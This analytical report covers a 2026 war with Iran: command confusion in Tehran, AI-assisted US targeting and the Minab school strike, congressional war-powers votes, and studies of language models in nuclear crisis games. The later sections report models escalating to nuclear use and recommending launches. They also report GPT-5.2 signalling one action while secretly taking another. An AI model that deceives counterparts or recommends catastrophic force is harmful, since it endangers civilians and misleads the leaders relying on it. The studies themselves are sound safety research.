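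The Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guard with perhaps a million members, held rallies of government supporters in city squares every night so that protesters had nowhere to gather. It also gave rifles to loyalists and taught men and women to use them. In August, Hossein Taeb, who had led the Basij during the crackdown on the 2009 protests, took charge of it again. Hindustan Times reports nearly 700 executions this year and describes them as a way to intimidate potential protesters.

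The newspaper also says that the war strengthened patriotic feeling. This is plausible, since people who hate their government may still resent foreigners who bomb their cities. But the newspaper cites no survey, and little reliable polling exists. People who may be hanged for opposing the government have good reason to hide their views from telephone pollsters, and online polls miss people whose connection the government has cut. The nightly crowds show the Basij's ability to organise but are a poor guide to public opinion, much as the crowds of July 1914 overstated German enthusiasm for war. Other Iranians may be silent out of support, fear or exhaustion.

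The only public pressure that visibly reached Iran's negotiators came from people who wanted a harder line. Mahroug quotes a slogan that demonstrators used against Ghalibaf and Araghchi in June, asking what had become of "the blood of my Leader". Ghalibaf's critics also accused him of calling the June agreement a memorandum so that parliament, where hardliners have a majority, would not have to ratify it as a treaty. Iranians who wanted peace at almost any price had no safe way to say so. The public did little to widen the war in March, when the commanders' instructions were already in place, but organised anger made it more dangerous for politicians to end the war.

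Trump's party lost the Senate in November, and his vice-president, JD Vance, blamed the war. Iran's leaders face no comparable deadline for answering to voters.

### Who can commit Iran's forces?

On paper, only the supreme leader can make peace. But Iranians had neither seen nor heard Mojtaba Khamenei by the end of November. The organisers of a ceremony in Qom on 7 July displayed a large picture of him, which RFE/RL thought was probably generated by artificial intelligence. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reports that Israeli officials believed he was badly wounded. Iranian officials say he stays hidden because his enemies would kill him, which is a reasonable fear. Written orders still appear in his name. *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* (Outlook India) mentions a message of 4 November and an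 official report that he had met military commanders on 31 October. But *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (ABP Live, 2026) reports that even the president has spoken of difficulty reaching him.

Under the constitution, the Assembly of Experts can declare a leader incapable of serving, and a temporary council then takes over, as one did in March. Nobody has invoked this provision. The Guard figures who helped to install Mojtaba have little reason to do so, since orders in his name carry an authority that their own would not.

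Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster that six people coordinate to make decisions. Hindustan Times believes they are Pezeshkian, Araghchi, Ghalibaf, Vahidi, Rezaei and Abdollahi. The German scholar Reinhard Schulze also counts six, according to Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026), but he replaces Pezeshkian, the president, and Araghchi, the foreign minister, with Mohseni-Ejei and Taeb. Schulze presents his list as an assessment of informal power, not as proof that such a committee exists. The lists differ on whether the men who sign Iran's agreements and talk to foreign governments are among the six. An American negotiator who relied on the wrong list could spend months persuading people who have no say over the missiles.

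Sanam Vakil, of the London think tank Chatham House, told Hindustan Times that Iran now has "no clear, final arbiter". According to the newspaper, though, the six decide faster than the elder Khamenei did, and sometimes more flexibly. In November they offered to let nuclear inspectors return within two days of a deal. A committee can end a war if its members agree and the forces obey it. But one member may change his mind or lose his post, and no one above the committee can make the rest keep the agreement.

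The enemy also has to decide what each violation means. When an Iranian projectile hit the cargo ship in June, Washington could not easily tell whether Tehran had broken its word, a faction had sabotaged the agreement, or a local commander had not heard of it. Schelling thought that a limit could survive a breach if the injured side took it for a local error that superiors would correct. Under mosaic defence, such an error is plausible, but it is doubtful that superiors would correct it. Trump seems to have stopped distinguishing between a local error and a broken promise by Tehran. According to Al Bayan's *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران*, he said that Iran's new leaders might be more rational than the old ones but would make a deal and break it the next day.

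The June agreement broke down because the two governments disagreed about who controls the Strait of Hormuz, and they would still disagree if the elder Khamenei were alive. In September Iran set seven conditions that it called non-negotiable, including war reparations and an end to sanctions. Confusion over command is therefore not the main reason for the deadlock, but doubt about who can deliver an agreement reduces what the other side will concede. If the United States is willing to lift its blockade in return for safe passage, but thinks there is only an even chance that Iran's forces will comply, it will offer less or demand that Iran act first. Iran has reason to refuse, since it does not trust Washington either.

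A trial halt would help to answer the question. The joint command could announce a one-week halt to one kind of attack in one area, and the other side could watch whether those attacks stopped. The halt of 8 June worked somewhat like this. If Abdollahi ordered a short halt and the forces obeyed, negotiators would learn more than they would from another signature by Pezeshkian, although Iran would need both the order and the signature to make a lasting commitment.

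Mines would remain a problem even if every unit obeyed its orders. A mine explodes under whatever ship sets it off, and no order can call it back, which makes it the nearest real counterpart to the coastal battery in the opening example. In recent months Iran has reported that several ships struck mines in the strait, including two oil tankers on 29 November. Its reports call for some caution. According to Al Bayan, British maritime authorities said earlier that month that unidentified projectiles had hit two tankers, while Iran's navy said that a tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine in a prohibited zone. A government that does not want to say who fired can conveniently blame a mine, because the mine may have been there since before the truce.

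On 9 November Pezeshkian said that Mojtaba Khamenei had told officials to end the state of "neither war nor peace". Two weeks later Ghalibaf was still asking in public how to do this and who should do it, according to Arutz Sheva's *יו"ר הפרלמנט האיראני*. At about the same time, Trump told Fox News that he was inclined to begin another large campaign after the new year if there was no agreement. Under its devolved chain of command, Iran would keep firing missiles throughout such a campaign. But if the attackers killed Abdollahi and his staff, Iran would have to rebuild the joint command before anyone could repeat the halt of 8 June.

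## The American and Israeli campaign against Iran: software in targeting

Throughout the same war, American and Israeli leaders were alive, in office and in contact with their forces. Donald Trump ordered a halt to the bombing more than once, and his forces stopped. Those forces also relied on software to choose targets, on a larger scale than in any earlier American war. Because Washington had none of the confusion in Tehran, this campaign should show whether automation alone takes control away from political leaders.

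### From sensor data to a strike order

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is a decision-support system that grew out of a project begun in 2017 to sort through drone video. The third step below comes from Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), and the others follow CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

1. Collection. The software puts satellite images, drone video, radar returns and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
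2. Detection. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen, and analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. Ranking. Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. Commanders can list targets by type, such as "radar station" or "senior commander", and rank them by importance.
4. Matching. An algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles for each target and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
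5. Strike and assessment. A user orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result.

Several people still work on a strike after the target list is made and before weapons are launched. According to Defense One (2026), a "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike, planners turn the list into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for individual units. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. In a March statement printed by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

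Officers approve targets, while the president approves a campaign or a day's plan. Both depend on information that Maven assembles. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft has to check it against sources outside the system to find a mistake. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, though they had seconds to decide and a lawyer usually has longer.

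In Gaza, Israeli forces used two systems of their own, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Much less is public about how Israel chose its targets in Iran.

### Targets struck and time saved

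The attackers and their supplier provided most of the figures for the campaign. Defence Industry Europe published Cooper's count for mid-March, and Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* included the administration's count for the end of the month.

| Period from 28 February | Targets struck | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Press and think-tank reports, including CSIS |
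| To mid-March | More than 5,500 | Admiral Cooper |
| To day 32 | 11,000 | The Trump administration |
| To day 38 | More than 13,000 | The White House, on 8 April |

The last figure works out at about 340 targets a day, which fits an independent estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, reports that Maven recognises objects with roughly 60% accuracy, so the analysts who check its labels are essential.

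Cooper said that AI tools turned work that had taken hours or days into seconds. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that in 2003 between 50 and 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 in two weeks. By his figures, that is more than a thousandfold reduction in labour per target. Sankar was promoting his own product, and his count evidently leaves out the analysts who supplied the intelligence and the officers who reviewed the result.

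### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) offers a more careful comparison, drawn from exercises before the war. Probasco interviewed soldiers and contractors who had developed Maven with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and attended one of their exercises. She reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the cell that had handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, tested how fast a cell could find and hit a target, but were a poor test of whether it would notice that a barracks had become a school.

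Software can do some of the work of the missing 1,980 people without loss. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his colleagues spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty full-time analysts would do only a third of that. The smaller cell also loses the chance that someone will notice something odd while copying a file from one system to another.

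Army leaders hoped that Maven would help firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour about what to strike and what to leave alone. At that rate, a cell of 20 could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each one two hours. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but this holds only if commanders use some of the time they save for checking.

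### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

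The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry, which still described the site as a Guard facility, went into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

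Later checks could have caught the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although the investigators did not explain why. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian deaths by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

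Former officers told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. They are right about the origin of the error, because the database was wrong before any software ranked the site. But the staff who expected Maven to warn them made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not detect. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* cites a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated data. If CNN is right, the failure was due less to misplaced trust in software and more to the deadline.

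Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says that it has already caught some. Such a check was evidently possible, so its absence in February was a choice about what to build. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them. Maven's longer record also does not suggest that faster targeting is more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

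Nobody has answered publicly for the strike. On 13 March Hegseth announced an investigation under a general from outside Central Command and said of the truth, "we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The next day Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By September the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not published it in late November, whereas the navy published its findings on the Vincennes within two months.

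In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Did speed change what leaders wanted?

In June 2025 Trump struck three Iranian nuclear sites and told Congress that the attack was "limited in scope and purpose", according to ABC News' *Senate rejects effort to restrain Trump on Iran*. Central Command already had Maven then. Eight months later he ordered a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Central Command had a more capable version of Maven by then, but the June attack shows that having the software did not by itself lead to a large war.

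Trump and Hegseth also loosened some of the limits. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" and made the cuts to the civilian-harm teams. Passion may also have affected the aims. *How an Iranian 'kill list' reshaped Trump's approach to war* (Datoc and Quarshie, 2026) reports that in July some of Trump's allies claimed a personal grudge was influencing his decisions.

The aims changed repeatedly, but they did not expand along with the target list, and the most ambitious came first. At the start Trump wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. By 7 March Washington was demanding surrender. In July American forces bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz to stop Iran attacking ships, and Trump threatened to seize Kharg Island, through which Iran exports most of its oil. By December he was relying on a naval blockade and said "we don't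 think we need an agreement any longer", according to CBS News' *Live Updates* for 2 December.

The Hormuz strikes are the best evidence on whether a supply of targets kept the war going. For about two weeks Trump approved a military strike plan every day, according to Anadolu's *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, then advised him to stop because most of the targets were gone and more strikes short of full-scale war would serve no strategic purpose. Trump halted the strikes on 24 July. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) adds that a shortage of interceptor missiles and diplomacy led by Oman also influenced him.

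A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Mail.ru's *Глава CENTCOM обозначил дальнейшие шаги по ударам по Ирану*, says that 20% of the original campaign's targets in Iran remained and that Cooper considered attacking them a likely next stage. O'Connor takes Cooper's advice to mean that the United States had mostly run out of targets, but it had run out only of those listed for a limited campaign around the strait. Trump could have moved on to the original campaign's remaining targets but chose not to, at least for now.

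Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks that counting strikes distracted them from asking whether the strikes would achieve anything. The White House's accounting of 8 April, which broke down 13,000 targets by type, gives this view some support. Other former officials say that the systems largely worked as their designers intended, but that the people using them could not keep up. O'Connor also observes that Curtis LeMay in Korea and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan ran short of targets long before such software existed, so the mistake of confusing destruction with success predates it.

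The decision to start a large war was political, and there is no evidence that anyone widened the war because Maven had produced more targets. Feldstein infers the leaders' state of mind from poor results, but bad judgement about Iran would explain those results equally well. The software still affected the choice in one respect, by letting a small staff prepare a very large first day of strikes on short notice. A president who wanted such an attack therefore did not have to wait months and hear objections in the meantime.

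Annett (2026) warns in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that fast systems "compress opportunities for political intervention". In July Trump had a chance to intervene every day, and he eventually did. But each plan he received was for another night of bombing, and he got a different choice only because a commander was willing to question the whole campaign. This supports Annett's other argument, that people influence a decision by framing the options as well as by approving the last step.

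### The decision to kill Iran's leaders

Killing Ali Khamenei on the first morning was a deliberate escalation. O'Connor lists him among the targets struck with Maven's help, but does not explain what the software contributed. A list that officers can filter by "senior commander" makes it easy to treat a leader like any other target, although killing a head of state has political consequences that destroying a radar station does not. A decision to kill a leader therefore needs separate approval from someone who has considered who will be left to negotiate.

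The attackers had a serious military argument for killing Khamenei, who commanded Iran's armed forces. They wanted to paralyse Iran before it could respond, and his death might have delayed retaliation, split the leadership or frightened his successors into concessions. But Iran's mosaic defence was publicly known, so they had good reason to expect Iranian units to keep firing without him. They also risked removing a man who might have restrained his commanders, the danger that Bracken saw in nuclear crises.

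The main objection is that a dead leader cannot order a ceasefire. The June 2025 war, which Khamenei survived, lasted twelve days, while the fighting in 2026 lasted more than five weeks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the attackers wanted far more in 2026. Iran's forces also obeyed the April ceasefire, so his death did not make a ceasefire impossible.

The lasting damage was to negotiation. In an essay for CEPA, a research organisation that studies European security, Enrique Dans argues that data and algorithms have made it possible to kill leaders on an industrial scale. He expects survivors to hide, trust only small and secretive circles, and give way to more extreme successors. This is opinion, but much of it describes Iran after March. An attacker who expects to want a truce could reduce this harm by sparing at least one office that can order a halt, along with its communications.

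### Voters, Congress and the 60-day clock

The AP Voter Poll surveyed more than 100,000 American voters for the November midterm elections. About six in ten said that the United States had made the "wrong decision" in taking military action against Iran, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. Some of those voters may still have wanted to finish the war once it had begun, so the figure does not measure support for withdrawal.

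Congress voted on the war more than a dozen times. The resolution the Senate rejected in November would have directed the president "to remove United States Armed Forces from hostilities with Iran", according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. The table lists the main votes since June and also draws on Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* and CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

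| Date in 2026 | Vote to end or limit the war | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Both chambers passed a resolution | Trump ignored it |
| 23 July | House passed one, 214–208; Senate rejected another, 47–49 | Trump halted strikes the next day, reportedly on military advice |
| 24 September | Senate rejected a House resolution, 49–50 | No visible change |
| 19 November | Senate rejected a House resolution, 48–51 | The blockade continued |

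The June resolution did not need Trump's signature, and successive administrations have held that Congress cannot bind a president this way. Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch the next day, and several then changed sides on a separate measure. In November the Senate held its first vote on such a resolution since the Republicans' heavy losses. Republicans Thom Tillis and Bill Cassidy, who had supported earlier resolutions, voted against this one. Tillis called it "just a statement from Congress".

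American law also has a limit that is meant to apply without a new vote. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president has to end unauthorised hostilities after 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. As the deadline approached in the spring, the administration argued that the ceasefire of 7 April had stopped the count, and on 1 May Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated". In July he reported that military action had restarted on the 7th of that month. A timer in a missile battery would stop the firing whatever the crew thought, but Trump claimed the right to decide when the days counted towards a limit that was meant to restrain him.

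Faster targeting further weakens a 60-day deadline for congressional authorisation. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States could hit on the first day. At a tenth of the campaign's pace, American forces would have hit only about 2,000 targets in 60 days, and Congress would have faced the question of authorisation before most of the bombing had happened.

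By early December, Benjamin Netanyahu was Israel's caretaker prime minister and his rival Gadi Eisenkot was close to forming a government. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December cites an Associated Press report that Netanyahu had been a "step away" from ordering new strikes on Iran, but held off because he could not get American support. His office called the report "total fake news". Opponents said a major new campaign could let him form an emergency government and stay in office. If the report is accurate, Washington restrained Israel when Israel's own politics had not. Trump then said on 4 December that Israeli strikes would "make sense" once a new government was in place.

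Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Tim Kaine, the senator who has led the war-powers votes, says they are considering limits on funding for the war. Trump has said he would be "okay" if Congress refused more money for it.

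## Crisis simulations in which machines decide or advise

In the campaign against Iran, software helped choose targets, but people decided whether to fight and when to stop. Researchers have tested having language models make those larger decisions or recommend them to a leader. A leader who cannot judge the advice is much like Wilhelm II in 1914, who had to take Moltke's word about the trains. The evidence comes from games and questionnaires, so it needs careful interpretation, but it already shows how easily the advice changes.

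### Games before 2025

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study based on a wargame in which people played governments with many autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, and the speed of those weapons then caused escalation that nobody had intended. RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. One game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But the players lost some control even though they were present, healthy and in contact with their forces, because the changes they made to signal resolve also changed how their weapons behaved.

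In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in the role of leaders. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later reused the design, describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

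In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had models and national security experts separately play the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. The comparison with people is valuable because most later studies lack one.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results are useful mainly as history. Rivera's team used GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and Lamparth's used OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

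### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much longer test for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns of five steps each.

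1. Reflection. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. Forecast. It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence.
3. Decision. It announced an intended action, the signal, and privately chose a real action, which could differ.
4. Resolution. The program revealed both actions together. The side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a wider gap between the two actions brought a larger gain.
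5. Accident. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

The two models moved simultaneously, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. Payne adapted Kahn's ladder to 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional measures, and ten nuclear ones. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical value. The values ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A side won outright by gaining five points of territory. Otherwise the side ahead at the end won.

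| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "limited nuclear use" (450) or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a nuclear threat against cities (850) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages count each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game against itself. At least one side reached 450, the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The count also includes every option above 450 on the ladder, and two of these, the threat against cities at 850 and a "final nuclear warning" at 950, do not involve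 firing a weapon. The 95% may therefore overstate how often a side fired one.

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence indicated that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from warnings upwards. Accidents happened in 18 games, and opponents generally treated them as deliberate. No model told its opponent that an accident was unintended, although the program prompted it to consider doing so. In 1973 Brezhnev excused Nixon's alert by supposing that the president's nerves had failed, but no model made a similar allowance for its opponent.

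In Payne's 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never offered the opponent anything when they did. They chose to return to pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7% of decisions. Because such a return is a withdrawal in the ordinary sense, Payne's most quoted finding, that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, is true only in the sense that no model conceded more than this.

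### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, although half of them ended in an outright win well before it. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. Its highest action in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and was between the threat against cities and the final warning when there was one. It reached 450 in all of its appearances with a deadline and in 17% of those without.

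Payne suggests that training on human ratings had taught GPT-5.2 restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. A leader who backed down in a game without a deadline would lose allies or standing, while in some games with deadlines he would lose his regime or his life. The first-strike scenario included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". These higher stakes could explain much of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

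Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 received the first-strike story without an enforced deadline and still reduced tension. Those rounds are the best evidence that the deadline itself mattered, but they do not seem to be among the 21 games. If the effect is real, it matters for forces that run on plans made in advance, because such plans create deadlines, like the one Moltke faced at Liège or the one facing a missile crew that expects to lose its launchers by nightfall.

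### Three turns of the regime survival game

Payne does not print a complete record of any game, but he describes the closing turns of one in detail. GPT-5.2 and Gemini played a scenario in which each side learned that its opponent meant to overthrow its government. Defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders. According to the briefing, the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but "all options must be considered". The game would end at turn 20, and GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.

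- Turn 17. GPT-5.2 signalled that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so.
- Turn 18. It signalled a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but chose a conventional offensive instead, which was far lower on the ladder.
- Turn 19. Gemini noted the gap between its opponent's words and actions, called the nuclear warnings a bluff and predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 signalled and chose several tactical nuclear strikes in the disputed territory, "strictly limited to military targets". It wrote that Gemini was likely to expand its own nuclear attacks and that it could not afford to wait. An accident then moved the action up three rungs, from 725 to 1,000, and the limited strikes became an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. The game ended, with GPT-5.2 the winner.

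Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. The record fits that reading only loosely, since its signal on turn 19 was accurate. Gemini was caught out because it could not see that signal in time and had seen an empty threat the turn before. (Some of the paper's notes say that GPT-5.2 chose the final attack, but the main text makes clear that it did not.)

The tactical strikes were deliberate escalation, but the destruction of the capital was accidental, and nobody could stop it once the strikes had begun. Gemini could not retaliate after it had lost because it had no surviving commanders with standing orders and no system like Perimeter. In a real war between two nuclear powers, GPT-5.2's side would probably have been destroyed within the hour and would not have been considered the winner.

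### One model, three answers

Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 as an adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend courses of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers put real countries in the deciding role and asked every question five times. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a game, with instructions to help their side win. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and the enemy could not retaliate.

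| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through an entire crisis | Reached 450 or higher in 64% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a side that cannot suffer retaliation | Recommended a launch every time |

The model's behaviour depends so heavily on the situation that no single rate describes it. Someone who read only one of these studies could conclude that it avoids force, takes risks or reliably recommends nuclear attack, depending on the study.

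The first two rows conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models made 658 choices. He lists 28 at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices. Small chances accumulate over a long crisis. If each decision carries an independent chance *q* of nuclear use, then over *n* decisions

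chance of at least one use = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. With *q* at 2%, roughly the highest rate in the benchmark, nuclear weapons would be used in 47% of such games. This calculation treats decisions as independent, which real ones are not, since one side's restraint may encourage the other's. Even so, a low rate per answer should not reassure a leader who consults a model every day.

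Every model in the benchmark recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, with threats making up between 8% and 22% of each model's answers on escalation. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and in 10% when the United States was. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different forces and doctrines. Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias because they have no neutral standard to compare it with.

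A leader relying on such advice would be more troubled by its inconsistency. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, so a consistent adviser is not necessarily cautious.

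### How a sentence changes the advice

Touchent tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's recommendation. In the prompts, the model's side was losing, level or winning easily, and Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. None of the prompts mentioned civilians or morality.

When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it did so in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. The language made little difference when a launch was the only way to avoid defeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate when its side was already winning was 53% in English and 13% in Japanese, but five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

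A second test used the easy win and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The top row uses the same English scenario throughout, so a faulty translation cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often describes their victims, and that models draw on that writing when they reason in Japanese. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. When Claude used moral words in its English reasoning, it launched in one run out of 13, and when it did not, it launched in 11 out of 17. That is only an association, and Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers.

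In the study, merely telling the model to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. An aide might add such an instruction hoping for a more careful answer.

Other small changes reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter tried two on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a version of Rivera's game. They lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and added a short instruction to the prompt.

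| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against the risk of unwanted responses | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a simple precaution can help, and that asking the model to think about de-escalation worked far better than giving it information about escalation. But they tested only one small model in one starting situation. Escalation still rose during the game with either precaution, though it ended about 40% lower than without one. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the gentler strategies may have achieved less.

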